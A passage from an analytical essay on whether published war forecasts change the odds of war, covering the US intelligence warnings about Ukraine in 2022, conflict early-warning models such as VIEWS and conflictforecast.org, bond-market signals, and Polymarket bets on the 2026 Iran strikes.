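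The warnings also included a forecast that was badly wrong. American officials told journalists that Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's army fairly quickly, and Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. PBS reported that American agencies later reviewed this mistake. A forecast of quick defeat can be self-fulfilling, because governments have little reason to send advanced weapons to an army they expect to collapse within a week. Gustafson and colleagues mention claims that the West could have sent more arms sooner if it had not overrated the Russian army. Ukraine held out anyway, but the forecast may have made its defence harder.

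### Zelensky's silence

Officials in Kyiv disagreed about the warnings. On 20 November Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February, and that Ukrainian and American estimates of the timing nearly matched. But many Ukrainian commanders expected the main fighting in the Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014, and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. Zelensky played down the threat for months. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging", and he did not call up reservists until 23 February, the day before the invasion.

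Zelensky defended this in August 2022 in Khurshudyan's *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky* for the *Washington Post*. If he had told Ukrainians to put money aside and store food, he said, "I would have been losing $7 billion a month since last October". He said people would have fled, the government would have run out of money, and when the Russians came "they would have taken us in three days". He was more concerned that a warning would make Ukraine easier to conquer than that it would cause the invasion.

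Zelensky also used the $7 billion figure, as the top of a range that started at $5 billion, for what the economy lost each month after the full-scale invasion began. His argument therefore assumes that a warning would have done as much economic damage each month as the war itself. At that rate, the losses from October to late February would have come to roughly $30 billion. By Zelensky's own account, Ukrainians were already moving money out of the country in December, January and February, because they could read the American warnings in the news. He could withhold only his government's endorsement of the forecast and any instructions about what to do.

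Zelensky could also have warned the public later than October. On the day of the invasion, a Ukrainian official told the Associated Press that Kyiv had been convinced for about two weeks that Russia would attack (the Indian newspaper Udayavani carried the report). Even at Zelensky's rate, a warning at that point would have cost a little over $3 billion. It would have given people time to leave the towns north of Kyiv and the army time to dig trenches there.

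Zelensky had other reasons besides money. In January he and his advisers told Blinken that the American predictions might start a war, and the Ukrainian official said that a mass mobilisation could have given Putin another pretext. Zelensky also complained that the warnings came without the weapons to act on them. "Why do I need all these warnings?" he asked Khurshudyan. He called them "general phrases", but Burns recalled giving him a fair amount of detail at their January meeting, including the plan to seize Hostomel airport.

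It is also possible that he did not believe them. In the interview he said that "we believed there will be an invasion" and that nobody believed it would be so brutal. But an intelligence adviser close to him said that, until the last moment, he thought Putin was bluffing. If so, the economic argument may be partly a justification after the fact.

The interview set off the first wave of public criticism of Zelensky since the invasion began. Stars and Stripes (2022) reprinted the *Washington Post*'s report on it that August. Sevgil Musaieva, the editor of the news site Ukrainska Pravda, was "personally offended" and wrote that the government should have weighed the $7 billion a month against the lives lost and the quick capture of the south. The journalist Bohdan Butkevich accused Zelensky of not putting the country on a war footing because he feared losing power. The author Kateryna Babkina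 called the failure to warn families with children, the elderly and people with limited mobility a crime. Valerii Pekar, who teaches at a Kyiv business school, defended the president, arguing that people who had read the news and not packed a bag could not claim they had no warning.

Pekar's defence works better for people who were free to leave than for elderly villagers on the northern border, who needed transport more than news. The silence also hurt Ukraine militarily. Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, had pressed for faster mobilisation and met political resistance. When Russia attacked, its troops outnumbered Ukraine's by twelve to one north of Kyiv. But the Ukrainians, helped by American intelligence, repelled the landing at Hostomel, and the capital held. Nobody knows how Ukraine would have fared with its reserves in place, so the outcome shows only that the silence was not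 fatal, though Zelensky takes it as proof that he was right.

### The effect on Moscow

Biden administration officials hoped that releasing intelligence would dissuade Russia from invading, though perhaps without much confidence. Blinken later said that they had tried "because maybe there was a way of averting a war", and the State Department's spokesman said the releases were meant to dissuade Russia. The Diplomat (2022) doubted that the administration ever expected leaks to do so.

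The political scientists Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman had already studied this use of intelligence, mainly in Israeli practice, and called it "coercive disclosure". As Jones summarizes it, a government reveals what it knows of an opponent's plans to so many audiences at once that the opponent cannot dismiss the revelations. Gurantz adds that this might sometimes work because leaders care about having an excuse for war, and some have delayed attacks or given up a first strike for lack of one. But Gurantz also cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who observed that in some crises one side has already decided to fight and is only looking for a justification. Exposing such a government's pretexts may embarrass it without stopping it.

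Publication gave Putin little new information about what Washington suspected, because Burns had told him a month before the *Washington Post* published anything. It showed him how detailed the American evidence was, and that the rest of the world now had some of it. If publication was going to change his mind, it would mostly have been through other people's reactions, and few of those were frightening. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight. Putin expected Russia's financial reserves to carry it through sanctions and Ukraine to fall quickly. If he read the American forecast of a swift Russian victory, it can only have encouraged him.

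Because Ukraine called up its reserves so late, the published forecast also had little chance to deter Russia the way warnings do in the defence example. Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, wished Ukraine had mobilised earlier but did not think doing so would have stopped the invasion.

Riemer concluded that Russia was too determined and that the harm to its image was too small to matter. Jones also cites Bettina Renz, who argues that the West could hardly have failed at deterrence because it never had a strategy for deterring an invasion. Gurantz points to a trade-off in the American approach. Holding back troops helped show that Russia was the aggressor, but such restraint can weaken deterrence.

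Warner said on the day of the invasion that the warnings had pushed "the Russian timeline back". NBC Washington reported that Mike Turner, the top Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, agreed that they had slowed Putin. Blinken is convinced that calling Putin out in public delayed the attack, and Jones accepts that there was a delay. But the Ukrainian official who spoke to the Associated Press on the day of the invasion said, "Unfortunately there was zero deterrence."

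The evidence that the warnings delayed the invasion is weak. When 20 January and 16 February passed without an attack, outsiders could not tell whether Putin had postponed it or the Americans had the date wrong. Israel faced the same uncertainty after its alert of May 1973. Estonia's foreign intelligence service had estimated that Russian forces would be ready from the second half of February, and the December leak had said early 2022. The invasion's timing fits both forecasts without any postponement. Jones describes how exposure could have caused doubt and distrust in Moscow, but does not identify any order that changed because of it.

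There is slightly better evidence that the releases disturbed lower-ranking officials. According to American intercepts, some Russian intelligence and military officers were upset that their plans had become public. Jones, citing Stephanie Carvin, thinks it likely that Russian agencies also spent time hunting for moles. Even so, Russia kept looking for pretexts, and in the last days it blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the Donbas and falsely accused it of staging a radioactive incident. It then attacked on several fronts, much as the newspaper had described in December, so if publication changed the plan, it did not visibly change where Russia attacked.

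### What Russian records could settle

The invasion is only weak evidence for the verdict of "zero deterrence". Suppose that war was 90% likely without publication, and that an observer initially thought it equally plausible that publication had no effect or that it cut the risk by a third, to 60%. After the invasion, the observer should still give a 40% chance that publication had cut the risk. If the alternative to no effect were instead that publication raised the risk to 95%, the invasion would be almost no evidence for either possibility over the other. There is no good evidence that publishing the forecast changed the odds in either direction, and the invasion alone cannot show that it left them unchanged.

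Whether the warnings could have deterred Putin depends heavily on when he decided to invade. Burns thought he had decided by early November, before anything was public. The CIA's position through January was that he had not, and a senior official told The Intercept that Putin was "still keeping his options open". If Burns was right, publishing the warnings could have prevented the invasion only by making Putin reverse his decision. If the agency was right, there were at least two months in which publication could have influenced him, and his decision to attack anyway counts more heavily against publication.

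Dated versions of the invasion plan would test the claim that Putin slowed down. If a plan from November set the attack for mid-January and a later order moved it to the end of February, that would support Warner and Turner, especially if the order mentioned the leaks. But the order might give the weather or late supplies as the reason, and if every version had the same date, there was no delay. Since Russian troops attacked from Belarus, the Belarusian army may also have records of some of these dates, much as East German files preserved evidence about Able Archer.

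To learn whether the warnings changed the odds of an invasion, historians would need notes of what Putin and his few advisers said to one another between 3 December and 21 February, when he recognised the two separatist regions. They could look for a proposal to call off the invasion or to fight only in the Donbas, and for revised estimates of what sanctions would cost once the allies had agreed on them. The notes might also show that the warnings made an invasion more likely. Burns believed that Putin saw his chance to control Ukraine slipping away, and the publicity was bringing in Western weapons, so an adviser may have urged him to attack before more arrived. Interviews would be less useful, because anyone who took part in such a damaging war has reasons to misremember how it started.

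## Public early-warning systems for armed conflict

The American warnings about Ukraine concerned one war and drew on secret intelligence. Some researchers now use public data to forecast armed conflict in most countries, and they publish new forecasts every month. Two of the best-known systems are VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, and conflictforecast.org, run by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh with colleagues. These systems make thousands of forecasts, so researchers can measure how often they are right.

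### From death counts and news to a forecast

VIEWS forecasts how many people will die in fighting that involves at least one government, month by month for the next 36 months. According to PRIO, it also gives the probability that deaths will pass certain thresholds. It makes forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land 55 kilometres across. Its machine-learning models combine records of past violence with social statistics that change more slowly, such as infant mortality, schooling and women's employment. For 2026, PRIO expected about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and expected Sudan, Pakistan, Nigeria, and Israel and the Palestinian territories to be among the deadliest places.

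The website conflictforecast.org relies much more on news. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues describe its method in *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (2024). They collect articles published since 1989 that name a country or its capital in the headline or opening paragraph. By August 2023 they had about five million, some 70% of them from BBC Monitor, which translates broadcasts and newspapers from around the world. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, sorts the vocabulary into 15 topics, such as politics, the economy and military operations. Each country has a monthly score for each topic, in which older news counts for less.

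These scores go into a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree splits past cases by simple tests, such as whether more than a certain number of months have passed since the last battle death, and then calculates how often violence followed in each group. The site publishes the probability of at least one battle death in the next three or twelve months, the probability of "armed conflict" (a month with at least one death for every two million inhabitants), and a forecast of how many people will die. The "text" version uses only the news, while the "best" version also uses the history of violence. The site isn't meant to forecast invasions of one country by another, such as the war in Ukraine.

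### Easy countries and hard ones

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found that a country that has just stopped fighting has a nearly 40% risk of new deaths in the next month. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is about 0.2%. Almost nine in ten outbreaks come within two years of the previous one, so a forecaster who only looked up when each country last saw fighting would seem very good.

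The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model assigns more risk to a random case that ended in conflict than to a random case that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best version of conflictforecast.org scores 0.92 to 0.93 when forecasting armed conflict over the following year, but 0.84 to 0.86 for countries that have been at peace for more than five years.

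Peaceful cases vastly outnumber outbreaks, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, despite the high second score. If the researchers set the warning level low enough to catch half of all outbreaks, more than 80% of the warnings are right. In countries with more than five years of peace, a level that catches a fifth of the outbreaks gives warnings that are right about a fifth of the time. For every hundred such outbreaks, the model would raise about a hundred warnings, eighty of them false, and miss eighty outbreaks. The researchers made most of these forecasts retrospectively, since the site did not exist until July 2021, but they trained the model only on data from before each forecast date.

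Outside comparisons give some idea of how accurate VIEWS is. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tested a much simpler model that used only past patterns of violence, and it had an AUC of 0.93 over 36 months. The best VIEWS model did slightly better over the whole period but slightly worse in the first three months. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) looked at the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but seven squares actually had more than seven. The VIEWS map closely resembled a blurred version of the previous year's deaths.

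### Who reads the forecasts

Anyone can download the VIEWS forecasts. In 2025 more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS data from the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a United Nations platform, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders. The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but they rarely tell the researchers how. When the funder asked how far the forecasts had led to faster or better-targeted aid, the researchers gave themselves three out of five and said they had "no means to ascertain" what organisations were deciding. The British Foreign Office also has a model by Mueller, Rauh and Alessandro Ruggieri that forecasts conflict and simulates the costs and benefits of intervening, according to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*.

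The researchers know most about their project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which aims to build the forecasts into spending rules. Under a contract signed in July 2025, VIEWS is developing a conflict index for a fund that would pay out before a food crisis. It is also working on parametric insurance, which pays an agreed sum once an index passes an agreed level, without a damage assessment. The fund had not launched by February 2026.

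Other aid organisations are more cautious about automatic payments. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* describes a scheme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with two triggers. A model predicts which districts will have unusually large increases in displacement, and then local people look for signs such as roadblocks, disrupted markets or more activity by armed groups. The Start Fund, an emergency fund for aid agencies, does not use automatic triggers in conflicts. According to an article on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service, experts decide together when to release its money, and agencies can return what they don't spend if the crisis fades.

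With an automatic trigger, a small change in the forecast can decide whether money arrives, as with the 50% threshold for sending peacekeepers in the first section. Whether the money changes the odds of war depends on what it buys. Food and cash sent ahead of a war may save many lives without making the war less likely, in which case the VIEWS forecast of battle deaths stays valid. VIEWS is also building forecasts of how many people will need humanitarian aid. Aid sent in response would be much more likely to invalidate those forecasts, because its purpose is to reduce the number of people in need.

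### How successful aid can spoil the model

Suppose a fund monitors a region where 100 districts show the same warning signs each year, and conflict breaks out in 30% of such districts without aid. The forecasting model is trained on ten years of records from before the fund existed, with 1,000 of these cases and 300 conflicts. The fund sends aid whenever the model's risk estimate is above 20%, and the aid cuts the risk to 6%. Each year, researchers add the new cases and retrain the model, which has no information about aid.

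| Year of the scheme | Risk according to the model | Aid sent? | Conflicts that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | yes | 6 |
| 5 | 23.1% | yes | 6 |
| 8 | 20.1% | yes | 6 |
| 9 | 19.3% | no | 30 |
| 10 | 19.9% | no | 30 |
| 11 | 20.4% | yes | 6 |

After eight years of successful aid, the warning signs look harmless in the model's training data, so the fund stops sending aid and the conflicts return. The forecast then stays close to 20%, and the fund sends aid in about five years out of twelve. Conflict breaks out in about 20% of cases on average, so the model looks well calibrated. The rate would have been 6% if the fund had ignored the retrained model and always sent aid.

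The researchers could avoid this by recording where aid went and giving the model that information, so that it produces a conditional forecast of 30% without aid and 6% with it. But Mueller and Rauh point out that nobody currently measures prevention efforts outside countries with a history of conflict. Even with good records, a fund that always helps the riskiest districts would gather no new evidence about what happens there without help, and the old evidence would slowly go out of date.

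The distortion is probably tiny so far. The records behind conflictforecast.org go back to 1989 and cover more than 170 countries, so a few recent successes in preventing conflict would hardly change them. But individual cases may already be misleading. The model's reconstructed forecasts show a long period of raised risk in Lesotho around 2014, when there was gunfire in an apparent coup attempt. The death-count database records no outbreak there that year, so the warning counts as a false alarm. If diplomats had calmed the situation, the model would have been right about the danger but would still have learned that such situations are safe.

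When prevention succeeds, the forecast risk of conflict falls, and some of that fall is justified. Recent fighting is the model's strongest sign of danger, and Mueller and Rauh think a first outbreak can trap a country in repeated violence. A country that avoids a first outbreak may really be safer for years.

News coverage could cause the opposite error. If journalists report a country's high score, their articles become part of the model's input the next month and could raise the country's next score, much as the KGB's orders to look for signs of war produced reports of them. A few articles would make no difference for a country that newspapers cover heavily, but they might for a small country with only a handful of articles a month.

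### What a false alarm costs

Mueller and Rauh's framework is used to determine how high the risk of conflict must be before intervention is worth its cost. They illustrate it by assuming that a conflict costs $100 billion, a month of intervention costs $1 billion, and intervening before a real outbreak prevents it 25% of the time.

| | Conflict would otherwise break out | Peace would have held anyway |
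|---|---|---|
| Intervene | $76 billion | $1 billion |
| Do nothing | $100 billion | nothing |

If a war would otherwise break out, intervening has an expected cost of $76 billion, which is $1 billion for the intervention plus a 75% chance of a $100 billion war. Intervening makes sense if the risk of conflict, times the chance of success, times the cost of a conflict, is greater than the cost of the intervention. With these figures, the risk has to be above 4%, or above 20% if interventions succeed only 5% of the time. Mueller and Rauh applied the framework to their model's forecasts for 2005 to 2020 and got similar thresholds, 4.7% and nearly 20%.

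With the more effective interventions, a policymaker who followed this rule would have intervened about 25 times a month worldwide. Without intervention, conflict would have broken out in 16% of those cases. Since interventions prevent a quarter of such outbreaks, it would have taken about 25 interventions, costing $25 billion, to prevent one. Mueller and Rauh estimate the total savings at $13 trillion.

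That total is far too high. Their forecasts cover any month with at least one battle death that follows a month without any, and the framework assigns a cost of $100 billion to each of these outbreaks. They cite a World Bank estimate that Syria's civil war cost the country $226 billion in lost output by the end of 2016. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion, the risk would have to be above 40% to justify an intervention with a 25% chance of success. If the chance of success were 5%, intervening would not be justified even if an outbreak were certain. The formula is useful, but the case for acting at a risk of 5% depends almost entirely on the assumed cost of $100 billion.

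The chance of success may also be lower than 25%. Mueller and Rauh used their forecasts to compare countries that adopted power-sharing agreements with countries at the same predicted risk that did not. On average, the agreements reduced the occurrence of violence by 8% and its intensity by 18%. This result is closer to their pessimistic assumption, though other kinds of intervention may do better or worse.

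Governments may therefore have some reason to wait until a war starts. In *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, Mueller and Rauh (2016) examined this with an earlier model of civil wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Such wars begin in about 2% of country-years. To catch 90% of them a year ahead, the model also had to warn in 20% of the peaceful cases, or about twelve warnings for each war it caught. With fewer warnings, they estimated that governments would have to intervene five times for each war prevented, compared with three times for each war stopped if they waited until wars had begun. Mueller and Rauh thought this difference too small to justify waiting, since a war is much harder to stop once it is under way. Their estimates count every intervention in the right place as a success. If a quarter of those succeeded, it would take twenty interventions to prevent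 one war, and more than twelve to stop one if ending a war is harder than preventing it.

The 2021 framework treats each month separately, but a policymaker who fails to prevent a war can still try to end it. Rauh (2024), in *If You Only Have a Hammer*, models countries that move between risk states over time and a policymaker who chooses between early action and later de-escalation. In this model, good de-escalation can crowd out prevention because it reduces the savings from preventing a war. With the 2021 figures, if mediators could halve the cost of a typical war, preventing one would save $50 billion instead of $100 billion, and the threshold for acting early would rise from 4% to 8%.

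Rauh also finds that good prevention tends to make de-escalation more worthwhile. This is probably because prevention helps peace last, and mediators gain little by ending a war that restarts within months. When Rauh applied the model to monthly data for 2010 to 2022, the results favoured preventive policies that governments and international organisations currently give little systematic attention.

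### Warnings without a response

Much of the evidence suggests that few people act on the forecasts. The European Union's early-warning system combines a risk model with the judgement of diplomats and intelligence analysts. The Union's security research institute praised the system but said its weakness was the lack of any mechanism for sustained preventive action (EUISS, 2024). The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* blames inaction on a lack of political will, slow institutions and unclear responsibility, and adds that many systems raise the alarm only when a crisis is imminent. PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) described the same gap between warning and action in Germany, where the foreign ministry had invested heavily in a forecasting tool called PREVIEW.

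The content of the forecasts is another reason for readers to ignore them. Foreign ministries already expect heavy fighting in Ukraine and Sudan without a model. Warnings about countries that have been at peace for years are the most likely to change someone's plans, but four out of five of them are wrong.

However, all this evidence concerns slow institutions that would have to decide to spend money. Investors, local politicians and armed groups can react to a forecast within hours, and none of them has to report it. PRIO doesn't know who most of its readers are. A government might use a high forecast for one province to justify arrests there, and its opponents might arm themselves in response. There seems to be no documented case of either system making a crisis worse, but nobody has looked very hard, and a false alarm that provoked violence would be recorded as a correct forecast.

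By Mueller and Rauh's figures, the average intervention under their rule prevents $4 billion of damage and costs $1 billion. In 84% of cases, peace would have held anyway. If the intervention itself started a conflict in just 3.6% of those cases, the harm would cancel the $3 billion net benefit, so even a low rate of backfiring matters when most warnings are false. Food aid seems unlikely to backfire that often, but moving troops might, as in the mobilisation example.

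Today's published forecasts probably have very little effect on the odds of war. That could change if organisations like the FAO tie automatic payments to forecasts. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that their framework assumes risks do not react to forecasts, and that publication could make this assumption false.

### Do foreseen wars disappear from the record?

If warnings avert wars, the wars that remain should be the ones that few people saw coming. In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used the interest rates on government bonds to estimate how likely investors thought war was before the conflicts of 1816 to 2007. Investors tend to demand higher interest when they fear that a government won't repay. Consistent with this prediction, investors underestimated the risk before wars began and reacted with surprise immediately afterwards, and they had not improved in 200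 years. Chadefaux suggested that wars may be less likely when people predict them.

Investors would look surprised by wars even if they judged the risk correctly. Suppose a bond is worth 100 in peace and 80 in war, and investors correctly put the risk of war at 10%. The bond trades at 98. War comes in one case in ten and the price drops by 18, and in the other nine it rises by 2. A historian who looked only at the wars would see the price fall sharply every time and conclude that investors had been complacent.

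Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023) make this objection to Chadefaux in *Pricing Conflict Risk*. They argue that a fall in prices cannot show that investors had underrated the risk unless researchers also model what investors should have believed. They used daily bond prices to study 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries from 2004 to 2020. Two weeks after an outbreak that involved government forces, prices had fallen by about 1.2%, but they had barely moved after violence between non-state groups or attacks on civilians, which threaten a government's finances less.

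Rexer and colleagues then estimated how far prices should have fallen if investors had known everything about the conflict. Investors priced in only 14% of the shock at first and about 75% after 15 days, a delay the researchers attribute mostly to slow news. Prices fell most in countries with no conflict in the previous ten years and did not fall in countries that had been in conflict throughout. They also fell less when newspapers had covered the conflict beforehand. This suggests investors have sensible expectations about which countries are dangerous. But the poorest and most fragile states are largely missing from the sample because they can't borrow on international markets. The sample also begins in 2004, so it can't show whether investors in 1914 were complacent.

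Rexer and colleagues weaken Chadefaux's evidence for surprise, but they don't test the idea that foreseen wars get averted. Both studies start from conflicts that happened, so they leave out any that were averted. Suppose investors see the risk of war in 40 of 100 crises, half of the crises they miss lead to war, and foresight halves that rate. There will be 30 surprise wars and 10 foreseen ones, so three-quarters of the wars will be surprises. The same proportion would result if investors saw the risk in only a quarter of the crises and their foresight averted nothing. Of the crises that ended peacefully, though, investors would have worried about half in the first case and a quarter in the second. Even if they had worried about half, historians would have to rule out that they had panicked over bluffs.

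*Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) covers some of those crises. It uses more than 300,000 monthly bond prices going back to 1822 to study military threats as well as wars. Threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened states but not of the states that made them. Investors therefore react to danger before a war, but their reaction seems unlikely to help avert it, because it makes borrowing more expensive for the country that has to defend itself and leaves the aggressor's borrowing costs unchanged.

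Some wars have also happened despite being foreseen. *The war puzzle* (Brune, Hens and colleagues, 2014) found that since the Second World War, share prices have tended to fall as a large war became more likely and to rise when it broke out, unless the war came as a surprise. Chadefaux may still be right that foresight averts some wars, but the surprise in the bond data can be explained without that. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (Waldenström and Frey, 2007) found that Nordic bond investors saw the risk of war rising sharply between 1938 and early 1940. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940.

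## Betting on the 2026 war with Iran

Bond prices reflect the risk of war only indirectly, through investors' doubts that a government will repay its debts. On a prediction market, people can bet on the war itself. Polymarket is a largely offshore prediction market where people bet through pseudonymous cryptocurrency accounts. By May 2026 its users had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026). The prices are public forecasts of war that anyone with money can move, and they have no named author whose record or motives a reader could check.

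### How a war contract works

Suppose a contract covers whether the United States will strike Iran by the end of February. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" contract pays the reverse. If "Yes" sells for 60 cents, observers usually take this to mean a 60% chance of a strike, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and has a reason to keep buying, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the price is too high sell. The price depends on how much money each side is willing to risk, so a rich trader can affect it more than many poorer ones.

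The wording of a contract matters as much as its price. If "strike by the end of February" costs 20 cents and "strike by the end of March" costs 35 cents, the prices imply a 15% chance that the first strike will come in March and a 65% chance that there will be no strike by the end of March. A newspaper that reported the first price as "a 20% chance of war" would mislead its readers. To decide whether the event happened, the exchange relies on outside sources, such as a map of the front line for bets on the war in Ukraine.

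### The bets on Caracas and Tehran

At 2 a.m. on 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Betting on War* (Goldenberg, 2026) describes a new Polymarket account that staked more than $30,000 on Maduro's exit a few hours before the attack and made a profit of about $400,000. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have since charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts about the capture. This is probably the same bet, because the sums are so close. They imply that the buyer paid about eight cents a contract, so other traders priced the chance of Maduro's fall at about one in twelve.

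Iran was a much less secret target. The United States and Israel had surprised most observers when they bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. But in February 2026, analysts were tracking aircraft carriers and studying satellite images, officials were hinting at a strike, and traders were betting on whether and when it would come. Walberg (2026) recalls in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market* that much of the world was awake and waiting when the attack began early on 28 February.

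*Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* (Overton, 2026), an investigation for the charity Action on Armed Violence, describes suspicious trading just before the strikes and profits made by newly created accounts. CBS News reported in May that a firm had identified suspected insider accounts that had made $2.4 million on the Iran war and won 98% of their bets. Analysts see the timing and the win rates as likely signs of insider trading, according to CBS News' *Online prediction market traders make millions betting on U.S. military operations* (2026).

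A win rate means little without the prices paid. A trader who buys only contracts fairly priced at 98 cents should win 98% of the time and make no money. These accounts made $2.4 million, so they must have bought contracts that were priced too low, which makes the pattern harder to explain innocently.

Hindsight can also make lucky traders look like insiders. Suppose 300 newcomers each bet on one of thirty possible strike dates at random. About ten will pick the right date, and each will look like someone who knew. A fair test would select accounts without regard to their results, for example by taking every account that opened in February and staked more than $10,000 on a strike, and would count the losers as well. The evidence in the Caracas case is stronger because prosecutors have named a person with a plausible source of information.

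These bets could change the odds of war in four ways. Journalists may quote the price as a neutral forecast that readers then act on. The target of an attack may notice trades based on leaked information. A government may buy contracts to frighten an opponent. People who can start or stop an attack may own contracts on it. Researchers have measured only the effect of news coverage in any detail.

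### Prices quoted as news

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with news coverage. They collected 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets and used a language model to find sentences that quoted odds. It found 1,582, of which they could tie 918 to a particular market. Two people independently checked a sample of 303 sentences, and each judged at least 96% of the model's labels correct.

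The researchers then looked for sudden price jumps, which they call dislocations. They counted a jump when the price moved at least five percentage points while one-sided buying or selling was in the top tenth of that market's levels over the previous 30 days. They left out the last 48 hours before a market settled, when prices move towards 0 or 100% anyway. They found 44,976 jumps in 9,590 markets.

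To see whether jumps attract coverage, Ibrahim and Zaki compared how often articles on a market's subject quoted its odds in the three days after a jump with how often they did so in that market's ordinary weeks. The rate was about 33% higher after a jump. When they randomly relabelled which weeks contained jumps, keeping the topic and the week the same, at most one of 1,000 attempts gave such a large difference. The result held for sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency in both years, but not for technology, culture or weather.

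This does not show that the jumps caused the coverage. If an aircraft carrier leaves port, traders may buy and journalists may write about it independently. Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge this, and avoid words such as "drives" and "causes". Among articles published on days after the jump, the rate was still about 27% higher. That makes it less likely that the articles moved the prices, but traders may react to news faster than journalists publish it. A better study would change the displayed price while the underlying news stayed the same, or randomise which prices editors see. The researchers suggest that the dates on which newsrooms began receiving market data could eventually serve as a natural experiment.

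Whether journalists quoted a market depended nearly four times as much on how heavily people had already traded it as on the size of the jump. The researchers had expected the size of the jump to matter most. Only about 1.4% of jumps led to a quotation within a week.

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated what it would cost to get a false number into the news. In the least prominent fifth of markets, about $5,200 of one-sided trading typically accompanied a five-point move, but journalists quoted only 0.55% of the markets that jumped. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.93%. Dividing the cost by the chance of a quotation gives about $940,000 for the least prominent markets and $820,000 for the most prominent. All five groups fell between $0.7 million and $1.0 million, so none offered a cheap way to plant a number in the press.

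That figure is an average over many attempts. A trader who pushes one prominent market by five points spends about $57,000 and has roughly a one-in-fourteen chance that a journalist will quote it within a week. The estimate could be too high, because the trader can resell the contracts. It could be too low, because journalists may be less likely to quote a jump not caused by real news. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that the figure is not a price at which anyone could buy coverage. They could estimate the cost of moving a price for only 43% of the contracts they examined.

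Most traders can't risk a million dollars, but that is very little for a government in a crisis. The data also end before the Iran war and before Polymarket's January 2026 partnership with Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. Kalshi, a rival US-regulated exchange, has made similar deals with CNN, CNBC and Fox. Journalists probably quote odds more often now, which would make it cheaper to get manipulated odds into the news.

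A false price is useful to a manipulator only if it lasts long enough for people to read it. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long false prices last on Manifold, where people bet play money. They traded in 817 markets chosen at random, then recorded the prices every hour. The effect faded, but they could still detect it 60 days later. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside estimate of the probability, such as a bookmaker's odds. War contracts attract plenty of traders but seldom have a trustworthy outside estimate that traders could use to correct the price. The effect may fade faster on Polymarket, where real money should give people more reason to correct a false price, but in a crisis the price needs to stay false for only a few days.

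Whether other traders would correct a manipulated price also depends on how people respond to it. Suppose the price works like the institute's forecast in the mobilisation example, where the correct forecast is 40%. If a manipulator pushes the price to 60%, the risk of war rises only to 50%. Other traders can profit by selling contracts worth 50 cents for 60, which will push the price back towards 40%. But in the bank-run example, if a manipulator pushed the price from 10% to anywhere between the correct forecasts of 60% and 90%, the risk would be above the price. Other traders could then profit by buying, which would push the price towards 90%, so a manipulator could start a war by paying only to get the price past 60%.

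That would require generals and ministers to react very strongly to a betting price, and nobody has shown that they react to it at all. Ibrahim and Zaki measured how often journalists quote the odds, but they note that whether this changes readers' beliefs is a separate question. There is therefore good evidence that journalists quote the odds, but almost none for the later steps by which news coverage could affect a war.

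### Leaks to the target

An insider who bets on a secret attack can tip off the target, if the target is watching the market. If bets had raised the price of the Maduro contracts from 8% to 50%, his guards might have moved him. Goldenberg adds that Russia or China could find out who has access to secrets by placing large bets of their own and seeing who profits. An intelligence service could then recruit or blackmail those people.

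A target that tried to use the market as an alarm would get many false alarms. Ibrahim and Zaki found 44,976 jumps, nearly five per market over two years, even excluding the final 48 hours. A surge an hour before the strikes on Iran looks suspicious in hindsight, but an Iranian officer watching at the time would also have seen surges on nights when nothing happened. Insiders may not have caused that surge. Thousands of people were following the crisis that night, and some may have noticed unusual flights or heard a rumour.

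The prices could still be useful to Iran despite false alarms. As with Elazar's alert in 1973, a precaution such as moving missile launchers for a night is a small burden compared with the loss it might prevent. Large bets on a single date from new accounts would be a better signal than total trading, and Iran could also see these bets because a public blockchain records every Polymarket trade.

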